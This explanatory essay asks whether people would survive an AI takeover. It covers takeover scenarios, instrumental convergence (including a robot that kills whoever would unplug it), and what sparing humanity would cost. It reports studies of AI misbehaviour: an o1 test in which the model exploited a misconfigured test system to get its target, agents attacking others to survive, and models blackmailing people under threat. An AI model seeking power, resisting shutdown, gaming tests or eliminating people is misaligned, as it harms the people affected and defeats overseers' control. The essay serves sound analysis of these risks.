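# Would people survive an AI takeover? Extinction, subsistence and the competition for resources

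## The question and the possible outcomes

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems, acting against their developers' intentions, gain effectively all power over humanity. Researchers who worry about it usually have in mind *misaligned* AI, systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended. Experts disagree sharply about the danger. The philosopher Adam Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) that, of the three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, Yann LeCun has called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take it seriously.

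That dispute is mostly about whether a takeover will happen. Bales remarks that what would happen to people after a takeover has had comparatively little attention. The chance that a takeover kills everyone is the chance of a takeover multiplied by the chance that everyone dies if one happens. To use invented numbers, someone who puts takeover at 10% and extinction after a takeover at 90% gets 9%, and expects humanity to stay in charge. Someone who swaps the two figures also gets 9%, but expects humanity to lose power and survive.

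Writers often treat whether humanity loses power to AI and whether people survive as one question. The abstract of Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* refers to "permanent disempowerment of humanity, e.g. human extinction", which makes extinction an example of losing power. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) collects scenarios in which all or almost all humans die, and so does not separate worlds with some survivors from worlds with none. A leading argument for concern, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, has six steps, none of which is that people die. The steps are that it will become possible to build powerful AI agents; that there will be strong incentives to do so; that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; that some of the misaligned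 agents will seek power over humans; that this will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity; and that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, an event that permanently and drastically destroys the potential for a good future.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assumes that a takeover happens and estimates only what share of people would die. It puts the chance of extinction at about one in four. Power that AI systems obtain by paying people or trading with them does not count as a takeover, so long as the AIs largely keep their side of the bargain. Extinction means that the takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years. A person who agrees to become an *upload*, a brain scan that runs as a computer program, still counts as alive, but anyone whom an AI rewires without consent into someone with wildly different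 preferences counts as dead.

### Who holds power

Under human control, people decide what AI systems may do, though those people may be few and their rule harsh. Under AI control, AI systems decide, and people's survival depends on those decisions. Under peaceful coexistence, people and AI systems each keep some power and live in peace, whether through law, trade or fear of each other.

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a line or two. Conn does not group them, but they can be roughly grouped by who holds power, as shown below. Here, "superintelligence" means an AI far more capable than any human.

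| Who holds power | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| People | Enslaved God | People confine a superintelligence and use the wealth and technology it produces, for good or ill |
| People | 1984 | A human-led surveillance state bans certain AI research and blocks superintelligence for good |
| People | Reversion | Society returns to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish |
| Both | Libertarian Utopia | Property rights keep the peace among humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences |
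| Both | Egalitarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live together without property, on a guaranteed income |
| AI | Benevolent Dictator | An AI enforces strict rules and most people think this a good thing |
| AI | Protector God | An AI promotes human happiness while hiding so well that many doubt it exists |
| AI | Gatekeeper | An AI interferes only as much as it must to prevent another superintelligence |
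| AI | Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals |
| AI | Descendants | AIs replace humans, who see them as worthy heirs |
| AI | Conquerors | An AI gets rid of humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources |
| Nobody | Self-destruction | Humanity dies out by other means before it builds a superintelligence |

Gatekeeper fits awkwardly among the six futures under AI control, because the AI there holds little more than a veto. People survive in four of the six, but the list covers conceivable outcomes and doesn't estimate how likely each one is. The futures that are better for people also assume an AI whose goals already favour them. Zookeeper and Conquerors look most like what would follow a takeover by misaligned systems.

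AI could also gain control without seizing power. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue, in an abstract quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, that people could gradually lose their influence as machines outcompete them in almost all of society's functions, without any AI planning it.

### What could happen to people under AI control

Extinction is the worst outcome for survival, though Redwood Research says some fates could be as bad as death or worse. Mass death, which would kill most people but leave some survivors, could happen during the takeover itself. Redwood Research points out that killing many people might make a takeover more likely to succeed or power easier to hold afterwards, and that failed attempts along the way could also kill many.

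Survivors might live in captivity. In one of Redwood Research's scenarios, the AIs boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people live on in a shelter. In another, the AIs keep people only as uploaded minds.

*Subsistence* means that people get just enough food, energy and shelter to stay alive. They could be free to go where they liked and still have nothing more, because AI systems own or use almost everything else. Tegmark's list of scenarios, as Conn gives it, includes nothing of this kind.

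At the comfortable end of the range, Bales imagines humanity keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. The AIs might leave Earth alone because they care a little about people, or because people have weapons that could survive a first strike and do enough damage that taking Earth would not be worth the risk.

*Disempowerment* covers all the outcomes in which people are alive but no longer decide anything that matters about their future. Bales splits it into three kinds. Domination is illegitimate power over someone. A basketball coach has power over the team but does not dominate the players, because they consent to that power and benefit from it. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing something meaningful. Disenfranchisement is humanity's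 loss of influence over the course of civilisation. Zoo animals suffer all three, but people on subsistence may be incapacitated without anyone giving them orders, and the inhabitants of Bales's comfortable Earth suffer little besides disenfranchisement.

AIs could also gain power without people losing any. Dominating others takes power from them by definition, but gaining the ability to get things done need not. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and the patients gain too. Bales argues that the standard case for expecting AI to seek power concerns this ability. For human disempowerment to follow, the AIs must also gain the ability by depriving people of things such as land, or use it in ways that make the world less habitable.

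That step is most plausible for AIs with what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, which extend over long periods and large scales. A stock-trading system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, has a broad goal. A system that must advise on a single trade within the next minute has a narrow goal and would gain little from controlling a planet's resources. Bales grants that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if some AIs are vastly more capable than people and have broad goals, but considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative.

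### Why almost any goal could put people in the way

The classic reasoning comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses the word "drives" for tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so if it plans well, it will try to stop anyone from unplugging it. If it believes that the roboticist will keep trying, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

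The robot's goal also gives it a reason to acquire resources. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so breaking into computers and robbing banks would both serve the goal. Trade is one way to get resources that others hold, and Omohundro also lists manipulation, theft, domination and murder. In the conference talk *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) names the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter. These are useful for almost any goal, and people need them too.

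The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general claim *instrumental convergence*. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) quotes a definition according to which some intermediate goals raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Examples are staying switched on and acquiring resources. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a formal version. Their model agent moves among a finite set of states, each with a reward, and it cannot leave the shutdown state. Across all possible ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the agent does best by keeping its options open at least as often as it does best by shutting down. Roughly, if an agent can come to rest in any of ten places and shutdown is one of them, shutdown will be best in only one shuffle out of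 ten.

The main objection is that an agent won't necessarily do what would be useful to it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To support a prediction of catastrophe, the argument has to show that many agents would seek power *to a degree* that permanently disempowers humanity, and the usefulness of power is not enough to show this.

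Thorstad also rejects the counting of shuffles. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. The bad options outnumber the good one, but a decent person doesn't choose the good one by luck, because upbringing and moral learning don't give people values at random. Thorstad argues that training doesn't give AI systems values at random either. As evidence, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. This is fairly weak evidence, because a model that can explain why something is wrong might still do it if it had real power.

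Other philosophers take positions in between. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that agents with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards, among other things, preserving those desires and making choices that leave less to chance. Tarsney concludes that the convergence claim contains some truth but often predicts little, because without knowing an agent's goals we cannot always tell which of its options gives it more power. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

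Much of this debate concerns whether a takeover will happen. An AI that has taken over has already sought power on the scale that Thorstad doubts, and it is in the position where Tarsney thinks the convergence argument is most predictive. But the point about the bank still applies after a takeover. An agent can have several goals, and if one of the AI's goals, however minor, is that people go on living, the usefulness of their land and energy does not determine what the AI will do with them.

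### What the outcome depends on

So the outcome depends a good deal on what the AI wants and how patient it is. An *indifferent* AI places no value, positive or negative, on human survival. An AI with *slight care* prefers that people survive, but so weakly that it would spend only a tiny share of its resources on it. Economists measure patience with a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a payoff of 1 received one period later. With a yearly factor of 0.99, a payoff of 100 is worth 99 today if it comes next year and about 37 if it comes in a century. An AI with a factor close to 1 loses little by accepting a delay for people's sake.

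Competition among AIs could endanger people even if some AIs want to spare them. Redwood Research describes several AIs that fail to coordinate in an industrial race. If any one of them had to give up a substantial share of its resources to spare people, a motive to spare them may not be enough. Competition could also help people, who might ally with some AIs against others, as Bales points out. Agreements may still fail because of a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one cannot trust the other to keep it later.

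The outcome also depends on whether the AI needs people. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI systems are strong enough to overpower humans but still weak enough to want their labour or fear their resistance. AIs below the zone cannot rule people, while those above it have little reason to rule them and no selfish reason to keep them alive. AIs inside the zone might use force, but war uses up resources and they may gain more from trade. The principle of *comparative advantage* holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, but it does not guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to eat.

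Finally, Redwood Research expects that a takeover would probably lead to an *industrial expansion*, very fast growth of factories, power plants and computers run by AIs, first on Earth and then in space. Its later stages might include a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of solar collectors that captures most or all of the Sun's light, including the light that now reaches Earth. The *cost of sparing* is the share of its resources that an AI gives up by leaving people alive during this expansion. Redwood Research thinks this share is tiny for an AI without rivals. The share also depends on what the AI preserves. Uploads take the fewest resources, living people in a shelter take more, and an intact Earth takes the most.

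## One AI that is indifferent to people

Suppose that a single AI holds all power and doesn't care whether people survive. It seems to have no more reason to kill people than to protect them, and since the solar system is large, it might pursue its goals elsewhere and leave Earth alone.

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argued that an AI indifferent to people would not leave Earth alone. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. He assumes the AI is indifferent and sets aside whether it would be.

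### Fuel, sunlight and rivals

An AI could burn living things for energy. Soares estimates, from memory, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on a square metre in a day. Even if that held over the whole planet, the Sun gives off the same amount in less than a thousandth of a second, so an AI that can use the Sun hardly needs the biosphere. Soares replies that an AI that wants as much energy as possible will still burn the biosphere if that yields more energy than it uses up, however much it gets from elsewhere.

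The AI would also want the Sun. If it surrounds the Sun with collectors or takes it apart, Earth loses its light, and people die even if the AI never attacks them. Soares writes that the biosphere would freeze. That depends partly on where the collectors radiate their waste heat, because some of this infrared radiation could still warm Earth. But plants can't grow on infrared light, so harvests would fail either way.

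People who have built one superintelligence could also build another, which might threaten the first. Soares argues that killing people would be easier than securing all of the AI's infrastructure against whatever they build next, or monitoring people who are trying to evade surveillance.

*The Problem* (2024, last updated December 2025) sets out MIRI's current position. Besides the need for resources and the danger of a second superintelligence, it warns that self-copying machines might build so fast that their waste products and heat make Earth uninhabitable within a few months, a cause of death that Soares's essay doesn't include. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively. That figure includes the chance that AI takes over, and much of it depends on MIRI's belief that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the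 goals its developers intend.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

Earth catches about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of area πR², where R is its radius (about 6,370 km). At Earth's distance d (about 150 million km), sunlight is spread over a sphere of area 4πd², so Earth's share is (R/d)²/4. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026), a study of how soon growing energy use would run into physical limits, uses the same fraction. An AI that left a hole in its Dyson swarm just large enough to let Earth's sunlight through would give up that share of the Sun's output.

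The hole has to follow Earth around its orbit. Collectors at other distances from the Sun orbit at different speeds, so each would have to let light through whenever it crossed the line between the Sun and Earth. A simpler design leaves a permanent gap along the whole orbit, a band as wide as Earth. The band's area is 2R × 2πd, which is a fraction R/d of the sphere's area, or about 4 parts in 100,000. It would let through about 94,000 times as much sunlight as the moving hole.

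Both figures treat the Sun as a point, although it is more than 100 times as wide as Earth. If the swarm were at Mercury's distance from the Sun, a permanent gap that kept the whole Sun visible from Earth would take up about 0.7% of the sphere. The AI could recover most of the lost sunlight with more distant collectors that catch the light passing above and below Earth's orbit.

An AI would give up even less if it kept people alive but took most of Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky (2024) notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is about 4% of the world's present energy use and one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth. Crops typically store about 1% or less of the light they receive. At 1%, growing food for everyone would take 80 terawatts of light,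 about one part in 2,000 of what reaches Earth.

| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|
| Power for 8 billion human bodies | 2 parts in 1,000 trillion |
| Light to grow their food, at 1% efficiency | 2 parts in 10 trillion |
| A hole that follows Earth | 4.5 parts in 10 billion |
| A permanent gap along Earth's orbit | 4 parts in 100,000 |

### Heat before darkness

The by-products of rapid industrialisation would probably threaten people before the swarm did. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on Soares's essay that they would wreck Earth's climate, and that this matters much more than the swarm. Heat is the hardest by-product to avoid, because nearly all the energy that machines use on Earth ends up as heat, which the planet must radiate into space.

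Nachtrieb and Smith put the world's energy use at 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), or about 20 terawatts. Sunlight reaches Earth at about 173,000 terawatts. Earth reflects 30% of it and absorbs the rest, about 121,000 terawatts, which is some 6,000 times what people use. Twelve doublings multiply energy use by 4,096 and thirteen by 8,192, so industry's energy use would match the absorbed sunlight during the thirteenth doubling.

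A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. So if industry adds heat equal to a fraction x of what Earth absorbs from the Sun, the absolute temperature rises by a factor of (1 + x)^(1/4). The table applies this to today's average surface temperature, about 15 °C (288 kelvin).

| Doublings of energy use | Power in terawatts | Industrial heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
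|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 6 | 1,300 | 1% | 0.8 °C |
| 8 | 5,100 | 4% | 3 °C |
| 10 | 20,000 | 17% | 11 °C |
| 12 | 82,000 | 68% | 40 °C |
| 13 | 164,000 | 135% | 69 °C |

When industrial heat equals absorbed sunlight, the average surface temperature would be nearly 70 °C. These figures assume the atmosphere traps heat as it does now. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so the real warming would probably be greater. People would be in serious danger well before the twelfth doubling.

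Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that Earth would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year. They start from the temperature at which Earth radiates to space, about 255 kelvin. The ground is about 33 degrees warmer, so it would reach the boiling point sooner. The 15% is the recent growth rate of AI's power demand. AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so this rate is a poor forecast for all energy use under ordinary economic growth. But energy use may grow much faster than 15% a year in an industrial expansion run by AIs.

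If energy use doubled every year, industrial heat would take under 13 years to match the sunlight Earth absorbs, which is 121,000 terawatts. If it doubled every month, this would take about a year. MIRI's timeline of a few months would require a doubling every week or two from today's level. Human industry has never grown nearly that fast, but MIRI assumes self-copying machines could do it. The oceans would slow the warming only briefly, because 121,000 terawatts of extra heat could at first warm their top 70 metres by about a degree every ten days.

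All this applies to energy that Earth would not otherwise have absorbed, such as fusion power. Fusion fuel would not run out in time to help. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans hold enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion can burn, to supply 121,000 terawatts for about four million years. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because they mostly use light that would have warmed the planet anyway, but they take up land. In their simulation, panels cover Earth's surface by about 2100, which would leave nowhere to grow food.

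An AI could avoid overheating Earth by moving its industry into space early. Capturing the Sun's whole output would take about 44 doublings from today's energy use, and an evenly spread swarm of solar collectors wouldn't dim Earth by 1% until it was within seven doublings of completion. People might survive for a while between the move and the dimming. But an indifferent AI would move when that suited its production, and machines can work in conditions that kill people. John Clark Levin makes the same point about reshaping the planet in a 2026 forum post, where he writes that electronics can survive in far more climates than humans can.

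### What a short delay costs

To keep Earth livable, the AI would have to build more slowly at first or do more of its building elsewhere. Christiano guesses that this would delay it by closer to a month than a year. Redwood Research thinks the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year. Neither estimate comes from a model of how the industry would grow.

If the AI delays, it can obtain fewer resources, because the expansion of space is putting distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that something leaving Earth now at the speed of light could eventually reach the roughly 20 billion galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. This radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, which Ord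 rounds to one part in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year.

If the AI delayed by a month, it would therefore lose about one part in 60 billion of everything it could ever reach. It would have to delay by about five years to lose a billionth. Ord finds that the proportions are much the same for spacecraft at any speed from 2% of the speed of light upwards. The calculation assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating.

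Ord estimates that the reachable region contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, so even the Sun's whole output is a negligible part of the total. For an AI that plans to spread across galaxies, the main drawback of sparing people is therefore the delay. The sunlight lost through a gap left in the swarm for Earth matters to an AI that will never leave the solar system.

By Redwood Research's rough estimates, an AI could keep people alive by protecting Earth from catastrophic environmental damage, which would probably take less than a billionth of its resources. Keeping people only as uploads might take around a trillionth, which at Ord's rate equals a delay of about two days. Sheltering living people would take an amount somewhere in between. Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion by killing people, which is the same range.

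Ord concludes that a human civilisation has little reason to hurry into space. If waiting a year raised its chance of success by even one part in 5 billion, the wait would be worthwhile. But waiting a month for the sake of people would not improve an indifferent AI's chances or further anything else it values, and the AI would lose, on average, a quarter of a galaxy, or more than ten billion stars on Ord's figures.

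### Guarding people or killing them

Besides giving up some sunlight and time, an AI that spares people has to make sure they never build a rival. Another comment on Soares's essay argues that several superintelligent police for every human would use little energy compared with people's bodies, because the AI would only be making more copies of systems it already runs everywhere else. If each person's guards drew as much power as the person's body, people and guards together would need 1.6 terawatts. That is 8% of the world's present energy use, a significant burden for an AI that has only just taken over. Once the swarm existed, the same power would be about 4 parts in 1,000 trillion of the Sun's output.

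MIRI's own policy proposals also suggest that the problem is manageable. MIRI wants governments to prevent superintelligence by tracking the relevant computer hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. If governments could do that, an AI that had overpowered all of them presumably could too. It might only need to take away the chip factories and large data centres, rather than watch everyone all the time.

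None of this gives an indifferent AI a reason to guard people rather than kill them. Guarding people takes resources for as long as they live, and killing them all would free those resources. MIRI expects that an AI with an easy way to eliminate all rivals permanently would probably take it. Christiano considers this motive serious mainly for weaker AIs still fighting for control. A very powerful AI could use far less than a trillionth of its resources on guarding people and have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from them. But if the AI gives people no weight, even that small use of resources and small risk are reasons to kill them, and it has no reason to keep them alive.

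The heating of Earth would make people harder to guard. Levin argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil away would resist desperately, so the AI would be more likely to exterminate them than to let some survive. An AI that already holds all power may face people who have nothing left to fight with. But if they could still resist, the damage from its industry would give them a reason to do so, and that would give the AI another reason to exterminate them.

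### The billionaire and the $77

In his essay, Yudkowsky argues against the claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He compares Earth to a stranger asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77.18. Arnault had about $170 billion, and $77.18 is the same fraction of that fortune as the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Arnault could pay this without noticing, but that doesn't mean he would give it to anyone who asked.

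Yudkowsky's argument allows for Arnault giving some money away. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but he would do so because he wanted the cookie, and the size of his fortune would explain very little. Giving at random wouldn't help the stranger much either, because the fortune would run out after about two billion gifts of $77 and there are far more than two billion things to spend $77 on. People also couldn't count on buying the sunlight, because the AI might get whatever they offered for less elsewhere.

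The comparison only matters if the AI wants the sunlight that falls on Earth, and an AI content with a few gigawatts would not need it. Yudkowsky expects at least some AI to want all of it, partly because of commercial pressure on AI companies. If a system built by OpenAI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would count it as a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, its competitors would carry on.

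Yudkowsky also argues that training AI to solve harder and harder problems makes it more persistent. His example is a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the program o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a badly configured part of the testing system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had that copy print the secret text o1 was looking for.

Yudkowsky makes a more theoretical argument. If training leaves an AI with a hundred strange goals, he thinks at least one of them will probably be a goal that a little more energy can always advance, and that one goal is enough to make the AI want all of the Sun's energy. Even an AI that avoids effort might build a tireless one to do its work.

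The o1 episode is weak evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources, because the model was persisting in a task that people had given it. The commercial argument is stronger, because an AI satisfied with few resources is unlikely to be the one that took over the world. The argument from a hundred goals also gives some reason to hope that people would survive. If an AI has that many strange goals, one of them might concern people, and then the AI isn't indifferent.

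### Indifference and the size of the cost

Suppose that sparing people would take a share c of the AI's resources, that w is the largest share it would give up for their survival, and that killing them takes no extra effort. The AI then spares them only when w is greater than c. An indifferent AI has a w of zero, so it would not spare them even if doing so took only one trillionth of its resources.

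Killing people can take effort too, so an indifferent AI might not hunt down the inhabitants of a remote island it had no use for. But the heat and loss of sunlight caused by its expansion would reach the island without any extra effort. Those people would survive only if the AI stopped expanding, or happened to expand elsewhere, before Earth became unlivable. Redwood Research allows that an AI might not want a fast industrial expansion, perhaps because it dislikes change, but thinks people might still die as a side effect of its other activities.

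Redwood Research considers extinction after a takeover unlikely overall, but agrees with Soares that everyone dies if the AI has no motive of its own to keep people alive and nobody else gives it one. Christiano mainly disputes how likely this case is. When sparing people would use only a billionth to a trillionth of the AI's resources, even a tiny preference about them, for or against, would outweigh what the AI gains by taking their share. Christiano thinks an AI with no such preference could kill everyone incidentally, but considers this less likely than deaths from conflict among AIs, from a weak AI's struggle to take over, or from an AI whose goals conflict with human survival for some other reason, such as wanting to turn Earth into a giant data centre.

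## An AI that cares a little about people

If the same all-powerful AI has a faint preference for human survival, then w, the share of its resources it would give up for people, is slightly above zero. It spares them if w exceeds c, the share that sparing them would use up, which Christiano puts between a trillionth and a billionth.

The world economy produces somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that most societies would spend much more than that on things they barely care about, such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods who almost certainly don't exist. A billionth would be about $100,000 a year, roughly the cost of employing one person.

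A slight preference could also work against people. If an AI would give up a millionth of its resources to be rid of them, the billionth it would gain by taking their share adds little to its motive. The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether the AI's preference is for or against people, and Christiano complains that Soares's essay skipped this question. Soares had meant to discuss only an indifferent AI. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but doubts that this would do actual humans much good.

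### Where slight care might come from

Christiano set out his case most fully in a comment on another Soares essay, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Soares argues that wishing other kinds of minds well is a human value, which an AI won't have unless someone manages to give it that value. Christiano doesn't dispute that, but thinks an AI may end up with a tiny amount of kindness anyway, meaning that it cares at least a little whether weak beings that already exist get what they want. People have some of this kindness toward cows, which they kill for a substantial gain but wouldn't kill for an arbitrarily small one. Christiano thinks humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to protect the wishes of existing weak creatures.

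People care a little about cows, but they spend far more on eating them than on protecting them. Kindness only helps the weak if it doesn't conflict with a stronger preference. Such a conflict is less likely after a takeover, because the AI would gain so little from people's deaths.

Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they have some kindness. Christiano therefore finds it strange to be 90% confident that an AI would have less than a trillionth. A sceptic could say that every species thinks its own quirks are natural, and that humans single out kindness only because they happen to have it. Christiano answers that anyone who builds a powerful AI will wonder whether it will be kind to them, whatever their own quirks are.

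Training gives other reasons to expect an AI to care a little about people. Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of kindness, and developers then reward them for behaving kindly. An AI with many unrelated preferences is also more likely to have at least one that favours people. If it has n such preferences, each with probability p of favouring people, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With invented figures of n = 1,000 and p = 1/1,000, this is 63%. But the formula applies equally to preferences that go against people, so it shows only that an AI with many unrelated preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to people.

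Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that niceness would not arise by accident. But the essay allows that humans are good at spotting those who only pretend to care, so people who really care do better, and that developers could perhaps instil the same real care in an AI. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents. Early humans had to trade favours, weren't clever enough to keep exact track of debts and kinship, lived mostly among allies, and understood others by empathy. Yudkowsky might give aliens a 5% chance of being nice and AIs close to none.

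Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the list. If many unrelated factors raise or lower kindness, other minds will have their own factors, and their effects should tend to average out. Nothing on the list shows that humans had unusually favourable conditions.

A similar dispute is over whether an AI would be grateful to the people who made it. In *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but the young care for their parents in only a few species. This is a good reason not to count on an AI's gratitude, though Christiano's case doesn't depend on it.

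Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly dim, and it might have removed their kindness if it had continued as they became clever. Developers keep training AIs as they become more capable, so training might remove any kindness the AIs have. But training removes a preference only if it lowers the AI's score, and a preference for devoting a billionth of its resources to people would rarely do that. So Soares and Yudkowsky give good reasons to doubt that an AI would be as kind as people are, but much weaker reasons to think it would devote less than a billionth of its resources to kindness.

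### How language models weigh human lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what present models prefer when they gain nothing from either answer. They repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing from 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating Earth. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel any bias towards one letter.

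The researchers then looked for a single scale of value that would explain the answers. Each outcome got an average value μ and a variance σ², and the probability that a model prefers x to y was

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Random answers would fit no such scale. The larger the model, the better the scale predicted its answers, and the largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of cases.

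To compare lives, the researchers varied the number N of people in each outcome and fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, for each country. They treated a number of lives in one country as worth the same as a number in another when the two curves gave equal values. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

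These results are troubling, but a ten-to-one ratio matters little when sparing everyone takes a billionth of the AI's resources. An AI that cared a tenth as much about Americans as about Japanese people would probably spare both if it cared about the Japanese at all. For survival, it matters more that the model valued lives positively.

The ratios also depend on the wording. The original question calls the outcomes "observations about the state of the world", which a model could take as news rather than a choice. One reader who reran the test with a reworded question found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version, had much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. GPT-4o-mini also chose saving lives over receiving $30 more than 99.9% of the time, whichever option came first.

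A consistent ranking of outcomes need not affect what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the ranking method on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. The researchers then used the rankings in experiments on behaviour and concluded that the preferences did not work as incentives. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites other work from the same year in which models from different developers professed almost identical values but often did not act in line with them. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the context in which a model works also reshapes its preferences.

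Another test is how models behave under threat. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed two agents run by language models in a simulated world where energy was running out, and let them attack each other or share. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials under the default instructions but in 16.7% when the instructions called it a game. These figures probably stand for five attacks and one, since the reported averages and spreads fit six trials per setting. Some other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked in these trials. The victims were other programs, not people. *Survive at All Costs* (2026), which tests models on 1,000 invented cases of threatened survival, cites earlier work in which models under such pressure blackmailed people.

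These experiments are weak evidence about how an AI that could take over the world would behave. The models gave up nothing for the lives they chose, and training had taught them what a good answer sounds like. A far more capable system might be trained differently and later revise its own goals. The experiments do show that a model can easily state a preference for human lives, and that the preference may have little influence when something else is at stake.

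### Why a slight preference might get nothing

Whether an AI that cares slightly about people would spend a small share of its resources on them depends on how it values additional resources. Suppose it divides resources R among many uses, giving xᵢ to use i, and the uses have weights wᵢ that add up to 1. If it values each use at wᵢ ln xᵢ, its best division is xᵢ = wᵢR, so a use with a weight of one billionth gets a billionth of everything, however large R is. If it values each use at wᵢxᵢ, its best division gives everything to the use with the highest weight.

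A commenter on Redwood Research's notes pointed out that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, if an AI's satisfaction rises in proportion to the number of stars it controls, it will spare people only if it values their survival more than the stars it would lose by sparing them. On Ord's figures, a month's delay in expanding into space loses more than ten billion stars, and few people would say an AI cared only a little about humans if it gave up that many stars for them.

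Redwood Research replied that by slight care it means being willing to give up about a billionth of one's resources, even after learning how large those resources are. It finds this kind of caring natural and suggests that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. An AI could likewise care both about what it does to existing beings and about how matter ends up arranged. Another commenter thought it absurd to expect this of a superintelligence, because a mind that ignores scale in this way would be worse at many other things.

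The fruit argument is correct for an AI that only adds up the value of everything it controls, but not for one whose satisfaction levels off or one that treats killing as something to avoid in itself. GPT-4o's logarithmic curves are slight evidence for levelling off, but they describe its answers about human lives and wellbeing, and an AI might value galaxies differently.

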